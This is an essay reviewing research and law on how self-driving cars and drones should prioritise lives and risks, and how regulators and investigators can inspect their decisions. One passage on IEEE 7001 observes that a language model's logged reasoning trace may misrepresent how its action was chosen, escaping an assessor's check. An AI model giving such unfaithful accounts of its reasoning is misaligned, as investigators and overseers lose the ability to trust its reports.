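The largest attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT opened in 2016. Each scenario showed a driverless car about to kill someone, and the visitor decided whether it should stay on course or swerve. The scenarios came in sets of 13 and varied nine factors, including how many people would die, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status. By the time Edmond Awad and his colleagues published the results in 2018, people in 233 countries and territories had made about 40 million decisions.

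The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers also sorted 130 countries into three clusters. Visitors from the Western cluster (North America and much of Europe) were more inclined to let the car stay on course. Those from the Eastern cluster (which includes East Asian and Islamic countries) had a weaker preference for the young and a stronger one for people who obeyed the law. Those from the Southern cluster (Latin America and countries with French influence) favoured women, the fit and people of high status more than the others did. Visitors from poorer countries were more forgiving of jaywalkers. Hölzer (2025) points out in *Enter Technico* that no African cluster emerged because too few people there took part.

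Visitors to the Moral Machine website had to choose which side to save. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, that also let people ask for both sides to be treated equally. The share who wanted to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

The evidence on the preference for saving more lives is less clear. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose 2025 book on regulating these dilemmas is the subject of Hölzer's article, report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save the larger group and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the two figures appear to be reversed. If he is right, one of the Moral Machine's strongest results depends heavily on forcing people to choose which group to save. But fewer than a fifth of the answers in Tolmeijer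 and colleagues' survey used its "no preference" option. Perhaps people regard equal treatment as a principle and "no preference" as a failure to answer.

### Approving of a car and buying it

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who also worked on the Moral Machine, reported another problem with survey answers. Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs. If driverless cars are safer overall, a law requiring self-sacrificing cars might therefore lead to more deaths, because people who reject those cars would keep driving themselves.

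Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China a similar question. In the scenario, a car with failed brakes is speeding towards five pedestrians with its owner inside, and swerving would kill either the owner or one other pedestrian. Participants considered four ways to program the car and said, for each, whether they would design it that way and whether they would buy it.

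| Program | Would design | Would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sacrifice the few to save the many | 56% | 44% |
| Rawlsian: make the highest risk of death as low as possible | 58% | 56% |
| Egoistic: protect the owner | 39% | 42% |
| Hybrid: protect the owner, but otherwise save the many | 84% | 77% |

The gap of about 12 percentage points for the utilitarian car is a mild version of Bonnefon's finding. But the egoistic car was no more popular with buyers, so these participants did not simply want the car that would protect them.

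The hybrid's lead is hard to interpret. When the owner's life is at stake, the hybrid car kills the five pedestrians, just as the egoistic car does, so the 36-point difference among buyers can't reflect what the car would do for its owner. It may reflect approval of what the hybrid does when only pedestrians are in danger, or its more appealing description. Sui also always presented the four programs in the same order, with the hybrid last, so participants judged it after seeing the drawbacks of the others.

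### Risk instead of certain death

These surveys are about who should die, but a real planner mostly decides how close to drive to each road user. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports a survey about that decision, using a representative sample of the German population. Each participant saw a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and could move the car left or right in 99 steps. The chance of an accident was very small. It was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

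On average, participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, and they moved it further when the imbalance was greater. If they had cared only about avoiding accidents, they would have left it in the middle. The fitted trend implies a shift of about 9 steps as the imbalance grows from one against one to five against one. Participants also gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although they knew that a crash would be equally fatal to both.

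Some participants had to imagine that they were in the self-driving car. Moving it off centre increased their own chance of dying, yet they positioned it much as the others did. In a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly picked the middle as the safest position for themselves, so misunderstanding probably does not explain their choices. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be weaker when people face a risk of death rather than certain death.

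That is plausible, but participants did not have to buy or ride in such a car, and accepting a tiny imaginary risk had no consequences for them. The final sample is also less representative than the original one, because only 1,807 of the 4,104 people recruited answered both control questions correctly and could finish the survey. The results are still more useful for a planner than the Moral Machine's, because engineers can use a preferred position between two vehicles to help set the weights for risk, but not a preference for doctors over homeless people.

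### What vehicle experts think

Engineers already make many of these choices. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts. Of these, 33 had worked directly on developing autonomous vehicles and three worked for regulators. Each expert considered two cases. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details, for example by adding people or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the expert's answer would change.

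Thirteen experts kept their answers in both cases, eight changed both, and another eight changed one. Eleven wavered without settling on a new position, and six avoided the question. One of those six said that if the technology often had to toss a coin, it should be stopped.

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives as a reason for changing their minds or holding firm, making it the most common reason. Some argued that steering away from a group is also practical, because a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's. One expert rejected counting lives, comparing it to killing a healthy patient so that the organs could save ten others.

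Ten experts gave priority to the rules of the road, and ten to responsibility. In the boulder case, eight refused to endanger the pedestrian however many people were in the car, because the occupants had chosen the risk of travelling in it and the pedestrian had not. One applied this reasoning even to children in the car, since their parents had put them there. Five would consider a person's character or value to society. Three would always protect the occupants, and one of them had heard the same priority from several companies.

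Milford and colleagues cannot say which reason matters most to experts, because each interview took a different course. The interviews do show that experts in building vehicles disagree about whom the vehicles should protect. Several of their reasons come from everyday morality rather than engineering. An engineer knows better than most people how predictable a crowd is, but has no special knowledge of whether a passenger has accepted the risk of being killed by a boulder.

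### What ethicists think

Ethicists might be a better source. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 of them to judge ordinary driving situations. They used a model that divides a moral judgement into the agent's character, the deed and its consequences. In one scenario, a parent is rushing a child to school when the light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, stops or speeds up, and arrives safely or has a minor collision. The ethicists rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10. About half read the story and the rest watched an animated video of it.

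| Effect on the average rating | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Ethicists who favoured consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics (which judges actions by the character they express) did not differ detectably in how much weight they gave each part. Cecchini and colleagues conclude that designers could base a car's decisions on judgements that ethicists share. This does not follow, because two ethicists can disagree about a driver for reasons unrelated to their favourite theory, and the ratings depended heavily on whether the format was text or video. Designers who fitted a weight to the text ratings would build a car that was rewarded for running red lights, while the video ratings would lead them to build one that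 was penalised for it.

In a second study, 146 students watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect, at about 3 points, compared with less than 1 point each for obeying rules and avoiding a collision. But the characters were extreme, and the bad drivers included an abusive parent and a man who was violent to a stray dog. All the drivers were also human. People may see gentle braking or politely giving way as signs of good character in a self-driving car, but the studies did not test this.

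### Whether popularity can justify a priority

Paulo and Kirchmair argue that public preferences should influence regulation because moral theory is supposed to guide action, so the people who have to act on it must be able to understand and accept it. They want philosophers to contribute to public debate by clarifying principles, working out their implications and criticising them, rather than deciding for everyone else.

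Philosophers' own disagreements lend this some support. In one study that Paulo and Kirchmair cite, about 90% of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, and only about 10% thought it permissible to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Philosophers have tried for decades to explain the difference and still don't agree. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the puzzle famous, defended diverting the trolley in 1985 and rejected it in 2008.

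A survey can show what people prefer, but it can't establish whether they are right. If most people wanted cars to spare the rich, that preference would still be a prejudice. According to Hölzer, Bonnefon has explained that the Moral Machine included social status to show the limits of basing policy on such experiments.

Averaging the public's judgements can also produce a policy that nobody chose. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a driving algorithm trained on a representative sample's judgements could be a way to build consensus on acceptable risk. But if half the public wants the car in the middle of the lane and the other half wants it 20 steps closer to a driver travelling alone, the average is 10 steps closer. Even if most people would impose the extra risk on the lone driver, she has not agreed to it.

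Most proposals therefore combine public opinion with theory. Paulo and Kirchmair favour a method called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, which Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed in 2021. Researchers collect public preferences and remove those that result from bias or a badly designed question. They then compare the rest with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism. The more closely a policy matches both the remaining preferences and the theories, the more support it has.

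Hölzer objects that the book barely explains how to balance the two. Age is a good test. Moral Machine visitors preferred to spare the young, and a consequentialist who counts years of life would agree, but a deontologist who holds that everyone has an equal claim to protection would not. The method needs a further principle to settle this. It also depends on a moral judgement, since nobody can discard a preference as prejudice without some view of what counts as prejudice. That is a reason to make the judgement openly, but the public's answers can't replace it.

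### Augmented utilitarianism and the "experiencer"

*Augmented utilitarianism*, a framework by Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester, is a more detailed hybrid. It describes how people judge harm from three perspectives: the agent who causes it, the action itself and the person who suffers it. These correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, express the result as an ethical goal function:

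U(x) = w₁u₁(A₁(x)) + w₂u₂(A₂(x)) + …

Here x is a possible state of the world, each A is an attribute such as physical harm or legality, u converts the attribute into a value, and w is the attribute's weight. The car chooses the action with the highest U.

In this framework, an "experiencer" judges which attributes and weights are right. Gros and colleagues first describe the experiencer as a flexible moral authority, but in their method experiencers are people who represent society's values, appointed by a governing body or legislature. They rate the attributes, suggest missing ones and repeat the process as values change. The legislature decides which attributes the car may use.

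In the first test, 100 students and university staff in the Netherlands, all under 35, acted as experiencers. They rated each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5 in critical situations (where someone would probably be badly hurt) and in ordinary ones.

| Attribute | Critical | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Person's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
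| "Fair innings" (chance to live a full life) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The ratings help separate reasons that the Moral Machine combined. People may want to spare a child because she can't get out of the way, because her death would devastate her family, or because she has lived less of her life. Participants could also propose attributes, and their answers led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency.

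In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues then estimated the weights from the choices of 89 participants, mostly Dutch university students. Each participant made 24 choices between two actions described by six attributes, and could reject both. The resulting function first avoids severe injury and death if it can. If both actions would cause such harm, it picks the one whose weights add up to the higher total. It predicted 63.8% of the participants' choices. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because participants rarely rejected both actions.

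The published weights for critical situations lead to alarming choices. Severe injury scores 0.45 and death −0.70. A victim aged 80 or over scores 0, and one aged 20 to 49 scores −1.77. Other things being equal, killing the older person totals −0.70 and severely injuring the younger one totals −1.32, so the car would choose the higher total and kill the older person. A minor traffic offence, such as briefly entering a bus lane, scores −1.71. The car would therefore kill someone without committing an offence rather than enter a bus lane and severely injure the same person.

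Few participants probably believe this. The estimate for younger victims has a wide margin of error, and many of the estimates are strongly correlated, which usually means that the data could not separate them well. The weight for legality also conflicts with the first study, where participants considered legality much less relevant in critical situations. Correcting results like these is part of the experiencers' role in the framework, but someone must first work out what the weights imply and show them the cases. Experiencers who approved only the list of attributes could easily miss the problem, just as people could miss problems in the rules of Dennis and Fisher's smart home.

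### What the law already fixes

German and EU law have taken some of these choices away from survey respondents and engineers. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 non-binding rules for automated driving. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

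Milford and colleagues argue that experts who would save the larger group directly oppose the German code, citing Rule 2, under which protecting people "takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations". That rule puts people ahead of other benefits but does not forbid saving more of them. Rule 9 is the relevant one, and it is ambiguous about a planner that minimises total risk. Such a planner is a general program to reduce injuries, but in a particular crash it may do so by harming one person instead of two.

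Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, is binding. Section 1e requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must consider the importance of each interest and put human life first. If every option would endanger human life, it must not weight people by personal characteristics. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, contains the same ban and applies in every member state. It also forbids a vehicle from treating the lives of people outside it as less important than those of people inside.

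These rules exclude much of what the surveys measured. In a car covered by the German act, a manufacturer could not use the Moral Machine's preferences about age, sex, fitness or status, the "fair innings" weight, or the view of the five experts who would consider a person's value to society. The act appears to allow counting the people at risk, because their number does not seem to be a personal characteristic. Responsibility for the danger is also more about a person's conduct than who they are, although a court might have to decide whether it counts as a personal characteristic.

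Manufacturers give up little under the ban because, according to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes cannot even count the people in front of them. The ban also does not guarantee equal protection, since small children are harder for sensors to detect and a training set may contain too few examples of some groups. Tests that report only an average can hide both problems. A car that never weighs a child's life against an adult's may still hit children more often, and Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much of this inequality is acceptable.

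The law also leaves most everyday priorities open. The ban on using personal characteristics does not determine how much extra risk a cyclist should bear to save passengers a minute, or how far a car should shift away from a full vehicle and towards one with a single occupant. Public preferences are most useful here, because most of the options are morally defensible and the people who bear the risks can reasonably expect a say in choosing between them. These road-vehicle rules do not cover drones, but Dennis and Fisher's landing policy would satisfy the ban anyway, since it never ranks one person above another.

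### Whether owners should choose

In 2017, the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", which would let a car's user choose a setting between altruism and egoism, with impartiality in the middle. Drivers already decide how much risk to take for other people, and a recorded setting would show who made the choice. The knob would also avoid imposing one answer on people who disagree about self-sacrifice.

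But the owner's choice of knob setting also affects people who have no say in it. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner was safer than the ethical one for people in vehicles but more than doubled the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. If real traffic worked the same way, every owner could gain from the selfish setting at the expense of people outside vehicles. Competition between car owners would not correct this, because the people harmed don't choose the setting.

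The EU regulation appears to rule out the egoistic end of the scale, because it would value the lives of people outside the car less than those of its occupants. The altruistic end is easier to defend when the owner is travelling alone. With a child or a friend in the car, the owner would also be accepting a risk on that person's behalf. In a driverless taxi, the owner is a company, and a passenger who could change the setting for each ride would have little time to understand it.

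Owners could reasonably choose a slower route, gentler braking or a wider gap around cyclists, as long as every option kept the risk to everyone else within the same limit. A drone operator may likewise decide how much to spend on protecting the aircraft, but should not be able to protect it by endangering other people's property.

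## What regulators and investigators can inspect

Regulators and investigators need to check that a vehicle follows the priorities it was given. Before approval, a regulator can read the principles, such as the order of the rules in a rulebook or the weights in a risk planner. In tests, it can watch how the vehicle behaves. After an incident, an investigator can study the vehicle's record.

Suppose a car crosses a solid line to pass a cyclist and forces an oncoming driver off the road. The principles show whether its designers put the oncoming driver's safety above the passengers' time. Test results show how much room the car usually left in similar situations. Only the record can show whether the car detected the oncoming driver that time. If it didn't, its priorities had little to do with the crash.

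Ethics assurance cases mainly cover a system's moral principles, approval tests cover its behaviour, and event recorders and crash reports document what happened in an incident. Current law requires far more detail about behaviour and crashes than about moral priorities.

### Ethics assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety or ethical requirement. Safety engineers break a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these roads", into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Menon and Alexander extend this method to ethics in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*.

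An ordinary safety case can leave out who bears the risk. British law requires developers to make a system's overall risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but several designs can meet that standard while endangering different people. Menon and Alexander therefore want developers to describe each risk's size and cause, who is exposed to it, and where and when the harm would occur. A car that causes a traffic jam, for example, may harm a patient in an ambulance several streets away.

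A "risk profile" records how the developers traded these risks against each other. They may try to reduce every risk by the same amount, or to bring every risk to the same level. Suppose passengers face 2 units of risk and cyclists 6, and engineers can remove 2 units in total. Equal reductions leave passengers with 1 and cyclists with 5. Under the second profile, engineers remove both units from the cyclists' risk, leaving passengers with 2 and cyclists with 4.

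Menon and Alexander distinguish the professional conduct of the developers ("engineering ethics") from the ethics built into the car's behaviour ("implemented ethics"). Their template has five main claims:

- **A1:** the developers followed adequate engineering ethics throughout the project.
- **B1:** they specified the implemented ethics adequately, in line with the law and social norms where the car will drive.
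- **C1:** the design preserves the intent of those ethics, through a risk profile and the technical requirements that follow from it.
- **D1:** the car satisfies the ethical requirements.
- **E1:** the developers find and correct, as far as is reasonably practicable, any later behaviour that conflicts with them.

A short case for the solid-line situation could start from the overall claim that the car acts on its published priorities when it comes up behind a slow cyclist. In order, these are to leave the cyclist a safe gap, avoid endangering oncoming traffic, obey the law on solid lines, and save time. The figures below are invented.

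| Claim | What it means here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Engineers followed their professional code and could raise objections | Project audits and a log of objections and replies |
| B1 | The four priorities cover this situation and are lawful and acceptable locally | The written ranking, a legal opinion on when drivers may cross the line, and a consultation that included cyclists |
| C1 | The car leaves 1.5 metres beside the cyclist and crosses only where the law allows it and the oncoming lane is clear for 150 metres. Passengers accept an average delay of 40 seconds | The risk profile, and a document that links each limit to the planner's specification |
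| D1 | The car keeps to these limits | Results from 10,000 simulated encounters and 200 on a test track |
| E1 | It still keeps to them after software updates and in new cities | Monthly measurements from the fleet, and a rule that any closer pass reopens the case |

A regulator could challenge several parts of this case. If the gaps measured under D1 come from the car's own sensors, and those sensors overestimate distance by 20 centimetres, some cyclists get only 1.3 metres. Independent measurements on the track would show whether the sensors are accurate. But tests cannot show that 1.5 metres is the right limit, because that depends on the arguments under B1 and C1 about how much danger to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger 40 seconds.

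If tests show that the car breaks its ethical requirements, the developers revisit those requirements. If a conflict appears on the road, they return to an earlier step and reconsider what people in that environment expect of the car. Evidence that raises serious doubts about the developers' own conduct can stop the project.

The template assumes compliance with human rights law but otherwise prescribes no ethical principles. A company could therefore build a sound case for a car that puts its passengers first, wherever the law permits one. As a safeguard, Menon and Alexander argue that developers must tell both passengers and pedestrians about such a priority, because nobody can give informed consent to a risk without knowing about it. They acknowledge that pedestrians have never consented to the risks from human drivers either. Disclosure allows pedestrians to object publicly, but it falls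 short of consent because they can refuse the priority only by staying off the street.

Menon and Alexander leave a full case study to future work, so their paper provides no evidence about how much such a case costs or how often a regulator would notice a weak one.

### How the EU approves cars it cannot fully examine

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, fully automated vehicles go through type approval, in which an authority approves a design and the manufacturer may then sell vehicles that match it. Traditional type approval works well for brakes and headlights, which engineers can test in a laboratory.

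In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) cites three reasons, identified by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, why people cannot see how an algorithm works: companies keep it secret, most people lack the training to read it, and machine learning produces systems too complex even for experts. Eriksson adds that driving systems are different because some of their behaviour emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment. Even if a planner has a readable rulebook, an inspector could understand every rule and still not know how cyclists will react to a car that waits behind them.

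According to Eriksson, the regulation changes vehicle approval in three ways:

- It limits where and when the system may drive. The permitted roads, speeds and conditions are called its operational design domain.
- It tests the behaviour of the whole system in traffic scenarios instead of examining how each component works.
- It relies on road tests and on monitoring after sale, so the boundary between testing a vehicle and deploying it disappears.

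The manufacturer also has to submit documents. According to In Compliance Magazine's *EU Commission Issues Rules for Automated Driving Systems*, Annex I of the regulation lists the information that must accompany an application, and Annex II sets performance requirements for a range of scenarios and operating conditions. Annex III covers the assessment, including an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. An authority therefore learns something about the design as well as the behaviour, but mainly from the manufacturer's own description.

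Specific requirements are much easier to test than "soft" ones, which have no fixed measure. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) illustrates this with UN Regulation 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can submit a complete table of test results. For a soft requirement, the manufacturer shows how the system responds in relevant scenarios and argues, with quantified evidence, that the response is good enough. In the solid-line case, a legal minimum gap would be a specific requirement, while a duty to treat the cyclist considerately would be soft. An ethics assurance case could supply the argument that the car meets the soft requirement.

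The regulation was written for small numbers of vehicles, and a European Commission draft amendment describes the limit as 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. The draft proposed lifting this limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, dates from 3 March 2026. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, it adds technical requirements and validation procedures that open the way to mass production. Traffic in car parks is slower and simpler than on streets, so regulators can gain experience there with less risk.

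Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainties and that the public have become subjects of an experiment. Some of this is unavoidable. If a regulator wants no more than one death per ten million hours of driving, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with 95% confidence. That would take 1,000 cars about four years at 20 hours a day, and no authority could collect that evidence before letting the cars onto the road. His criticism is harder to answer on consent, since a cyclist on a public street never agreed to take part.

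*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) says the EU's AI Act treats many driving components as high-risk systems, with an emphasis on documentation, logging and human oversight. But the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because it leaves the detailed requirements for them to vehicle legislation.

### UN, British and American rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026. Under the UN agreement, a new regulation takes effect only after countries have had six months to object. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle. The regulation centres on a safety case from the manufacturer, supported by audits, tests and reports from vehicles in service. Menon and Alexander's template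 would fit into such a case fairly easily, because its claims about design and testing already refer to a safety case for evidence.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government must write safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for each authorised vehicle, and it commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

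The British Act allows a self-driving car "an acceptably low risk" of committing an offence. This is less strict than the traffic-law proposal by D'Amato and colleagues, which forbids breaking an explicit rule unless a collision is imminent. A car that occasionally crossed a solid line could pass the British test, depending on what the regulator accepts, and the Act would not require the car to represent a reason for crossing.

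In the United States, manufacturers have traditionally certified their own vehicles, so federal regulators see little before sale and rely more on evidence gathered afterwards. As *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes, a standing order from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. These reports help the regulator notice patterns, such as repeated collisions with stationary vehicles. The reports describe the crash and its circumstances, but not the options the planner rejected. Companies have also been able to claim confidentiality for parts of a report, including the written account of what happened.

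### Risk assessment for civil drones

European drone rules focus on the planned flight. Under EU Regulation 2019/947, a delivery flight over a suburb normally belongs to the "specific" category, in which the operator needs authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA:

1. The operator describes the drone, the route and the procedures.
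2. It grades the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures that soften an impact, such as a parachute, can lower the grade.
3. It grades the risk of hitting another aircraft.
4. The two grades together determine an assurance level from I to VI. Higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone's design, its maintenance and the crew's training.

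This method deals with most of the moral problem before take-off, since a route over fields endangers fewer people than one over gardens. It gives much less guidance on what a drone should do once it has lost power above the gardens. Two drones could have the same assurance level even if one would land on a stranger's greenhouse to avoid being damaged and the other would not. An authority that cared about this difference would have to ask for the landing policy and test it separately.

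### The ethical black box

In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) propose that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argue that people trust airliners partly because independent investigators examine accidents publicly, and that driverless cars need a similar investigation body. Charisi and colleagues add that the box should store the internal states of any ethical governor, so that investigators can find out why the machine chose wrongly.

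Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The box holds three types of record:

- One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person.
- One record gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- Many further records store the robot's operation over time. Their fields include sensor readings, camera images, the commanded and actual position of each motor, and "robot decision code and reason".

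When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. According to a footnote in the draft, a robot that answered users' questions by reading its own box would break this rule.

Only the robot's clock time and a checksum are compulsory in these records. The fields for what the robot sensed, what it did, and its decisions and reasons are all optional, so a robot could comply with the draft without recording why it did anything.

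Winfield and Jirotka expect driverless vehicles and drones to have standards of their own. A useful log entry for the solid-line case would include the estimated probability that a vehicle was approaching, the trajectories considered, their scores under each rule, and the trajectory selected. If the car estimated a probability of 4% when an oncoming vehicle was in plain view, perception or prediction failed. If it estimated 90% and crossed the line anyway, the fault was in its priorities or the code that applies them.

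Such a log would not take much space. A planner that compares 500 trajectories ten times a second and stores four 4-byte scores for each would produce 80 kilobytes a second, or about 7 gigabytes in 25 hours. Camera footage would need far more. A single neural network that goes straight from images to movement has no such scores to store, and its internal states are hard to interpret.

The length of the record also matters. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's event recorder as little as 30 seconds. If a car follows a cyclist for a minute before it pulls out, a 30-second record could miss the events that led to the decision. But a longer record stores more about passengers and passers-by. Charisi and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how long the record should be and how to protect privacy.

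### Who should see what: IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE for rating how transparent an autonomous system is. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a decision, in a form the recipient can understand. Since a passenger and a crash investigator need different information, the standard sets separate levels, from 0 (none) to 5, for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

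Winfield and colleagues give abbreviated versions of two of these scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Accident investigators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during the accident | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
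| 3 | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions | A "why did you just do that?" function |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | A "what would you do if…?" function |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | Not defined |

Each level for investigators includes the levels below it, but a designer can offer users level 2 without level 1. The other groups need different kinds of evidence. Certifiers start with documents on how the manufacturer tested the system, and at higher levels may receive source code, the materials to repeat the tests, and details of the training data. Lawyers can ask for the company's ethical risk assessment and, at level 4, complete audit trails. Level 1 for bystanders requires only that they can recognise the machine as a machine.

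A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a car with a good manual and no recorder would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say that a claim of compliance alone would therefore mislead, and that a company should state its level for each group. They want an ethical risk assessment to determine which levels a product needs. Level 4 for investigators seems a reasonable minimum for a delivery drone that may have to choose where to crash, because without recorded reasons nobody could tell whether it had a bad landing policy or failed to detect someone in a garden.

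A planner that uses a rulebook can easily meet Level 4 by logging the rule that decided its choice. A language model could log its reasoning trace, but the trace may not be what produced the action. The standard's definition requires honest information, but an assessor who checked only whether the log contained reasons would not detect a trace that misrepresented how the action was chosen.

### What the law makes vehicles record

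The EU has required event data recorders in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. These record data such as speed, braking and the state of safety systems around the time of a crash. UN Regulation 157 also requires cars with automated lane keeping to keep a separate, time-stamped log of each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure.

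In the solid-line crash, an event data recorder would show how fast the car was going and when it braked. A log like the one in Regulation 157 would also show that the software was driving and whether it had begun an emergency manoeuvre. Neither would show whether the car had detected the oncoming driver or why it pulled out. Together, they would supply parts of IEEE 7001's levels 2 and 3 for investigators, and nothing from level 4.

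Companies usually keep far more detailed logs for their own engineers, so the missing information often exists, but investigators depend on the company to hand it over. In a 2018 newspaper article, Winfield and Jack Stilgoe argued that self-driving car companies should not investigate their own crashes.

Antonio Avenoso, who heads the European Transport Safety Council, writes in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026) that new systems can steer, brake and overtake without input from the driver, who is still responsible for the car, but Europe has not changed how it monitors safety to match. A University of York paper on explanations in autonomous driving argues more broadly that rules on explaining automated decisions are too general to specify what a driving system must provide or for whom.

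### Inspecting reasoning or judging behaviour

Many regulators have good reason to concentrate on behaviour. A car's behaviour is what injures people, whatever principles are programmed into it, and driving examiners likewise assess learners on how they drive, not on their moral views. A behavioural test also treats all technologies alike, so a neural network that drives safely can pass without having to simulate moral reasoning.

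Behavioural tests have trouble covering rare situations and showing whether a car acted for a prohibited reason. A test that left out the version of the obstacle case with a 10% chance of a head-on collision would not distinguish a consequentialist planner from a deontological one, but an inspector who read their principles could predict the difference. The law also bans weighing people's personal characteristics, but a car might hit children more often either because it gives their safety less weight or because it detects them late, and the remedy depends on the cause.

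Reading the principles is useful only if they control the car. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) examines which explanations could count as evidence under four safety standards and guides. It derives 19 criteria and scores six methods on whether each produces the right kind of output. An investigator, for example, has to distinguish a root cause from a symptom. The most popular method, SHAP, ranks inputs by how much they mattered to a prediction, but a ranking cannot show that one thing caused another. Reasoning traces have a similar weakness, because they report associations and do not test what would have happened otherwise. Only the structural causal model, a graph that shows which factors influence which others, failed none of the criteria.

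This result depends partly on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They interpret "cause" strictly, as requiring evidence about interventions, and acknowledge that another reading would favour causal methods less. An explanation in the right form can also be wrong. In a test on 1,996 real driving clips, they disturbed the input in seven ways, such as adding fog, rain or darkness. The causal graph linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the car's path, but a direct comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips found that all seven had an effect.

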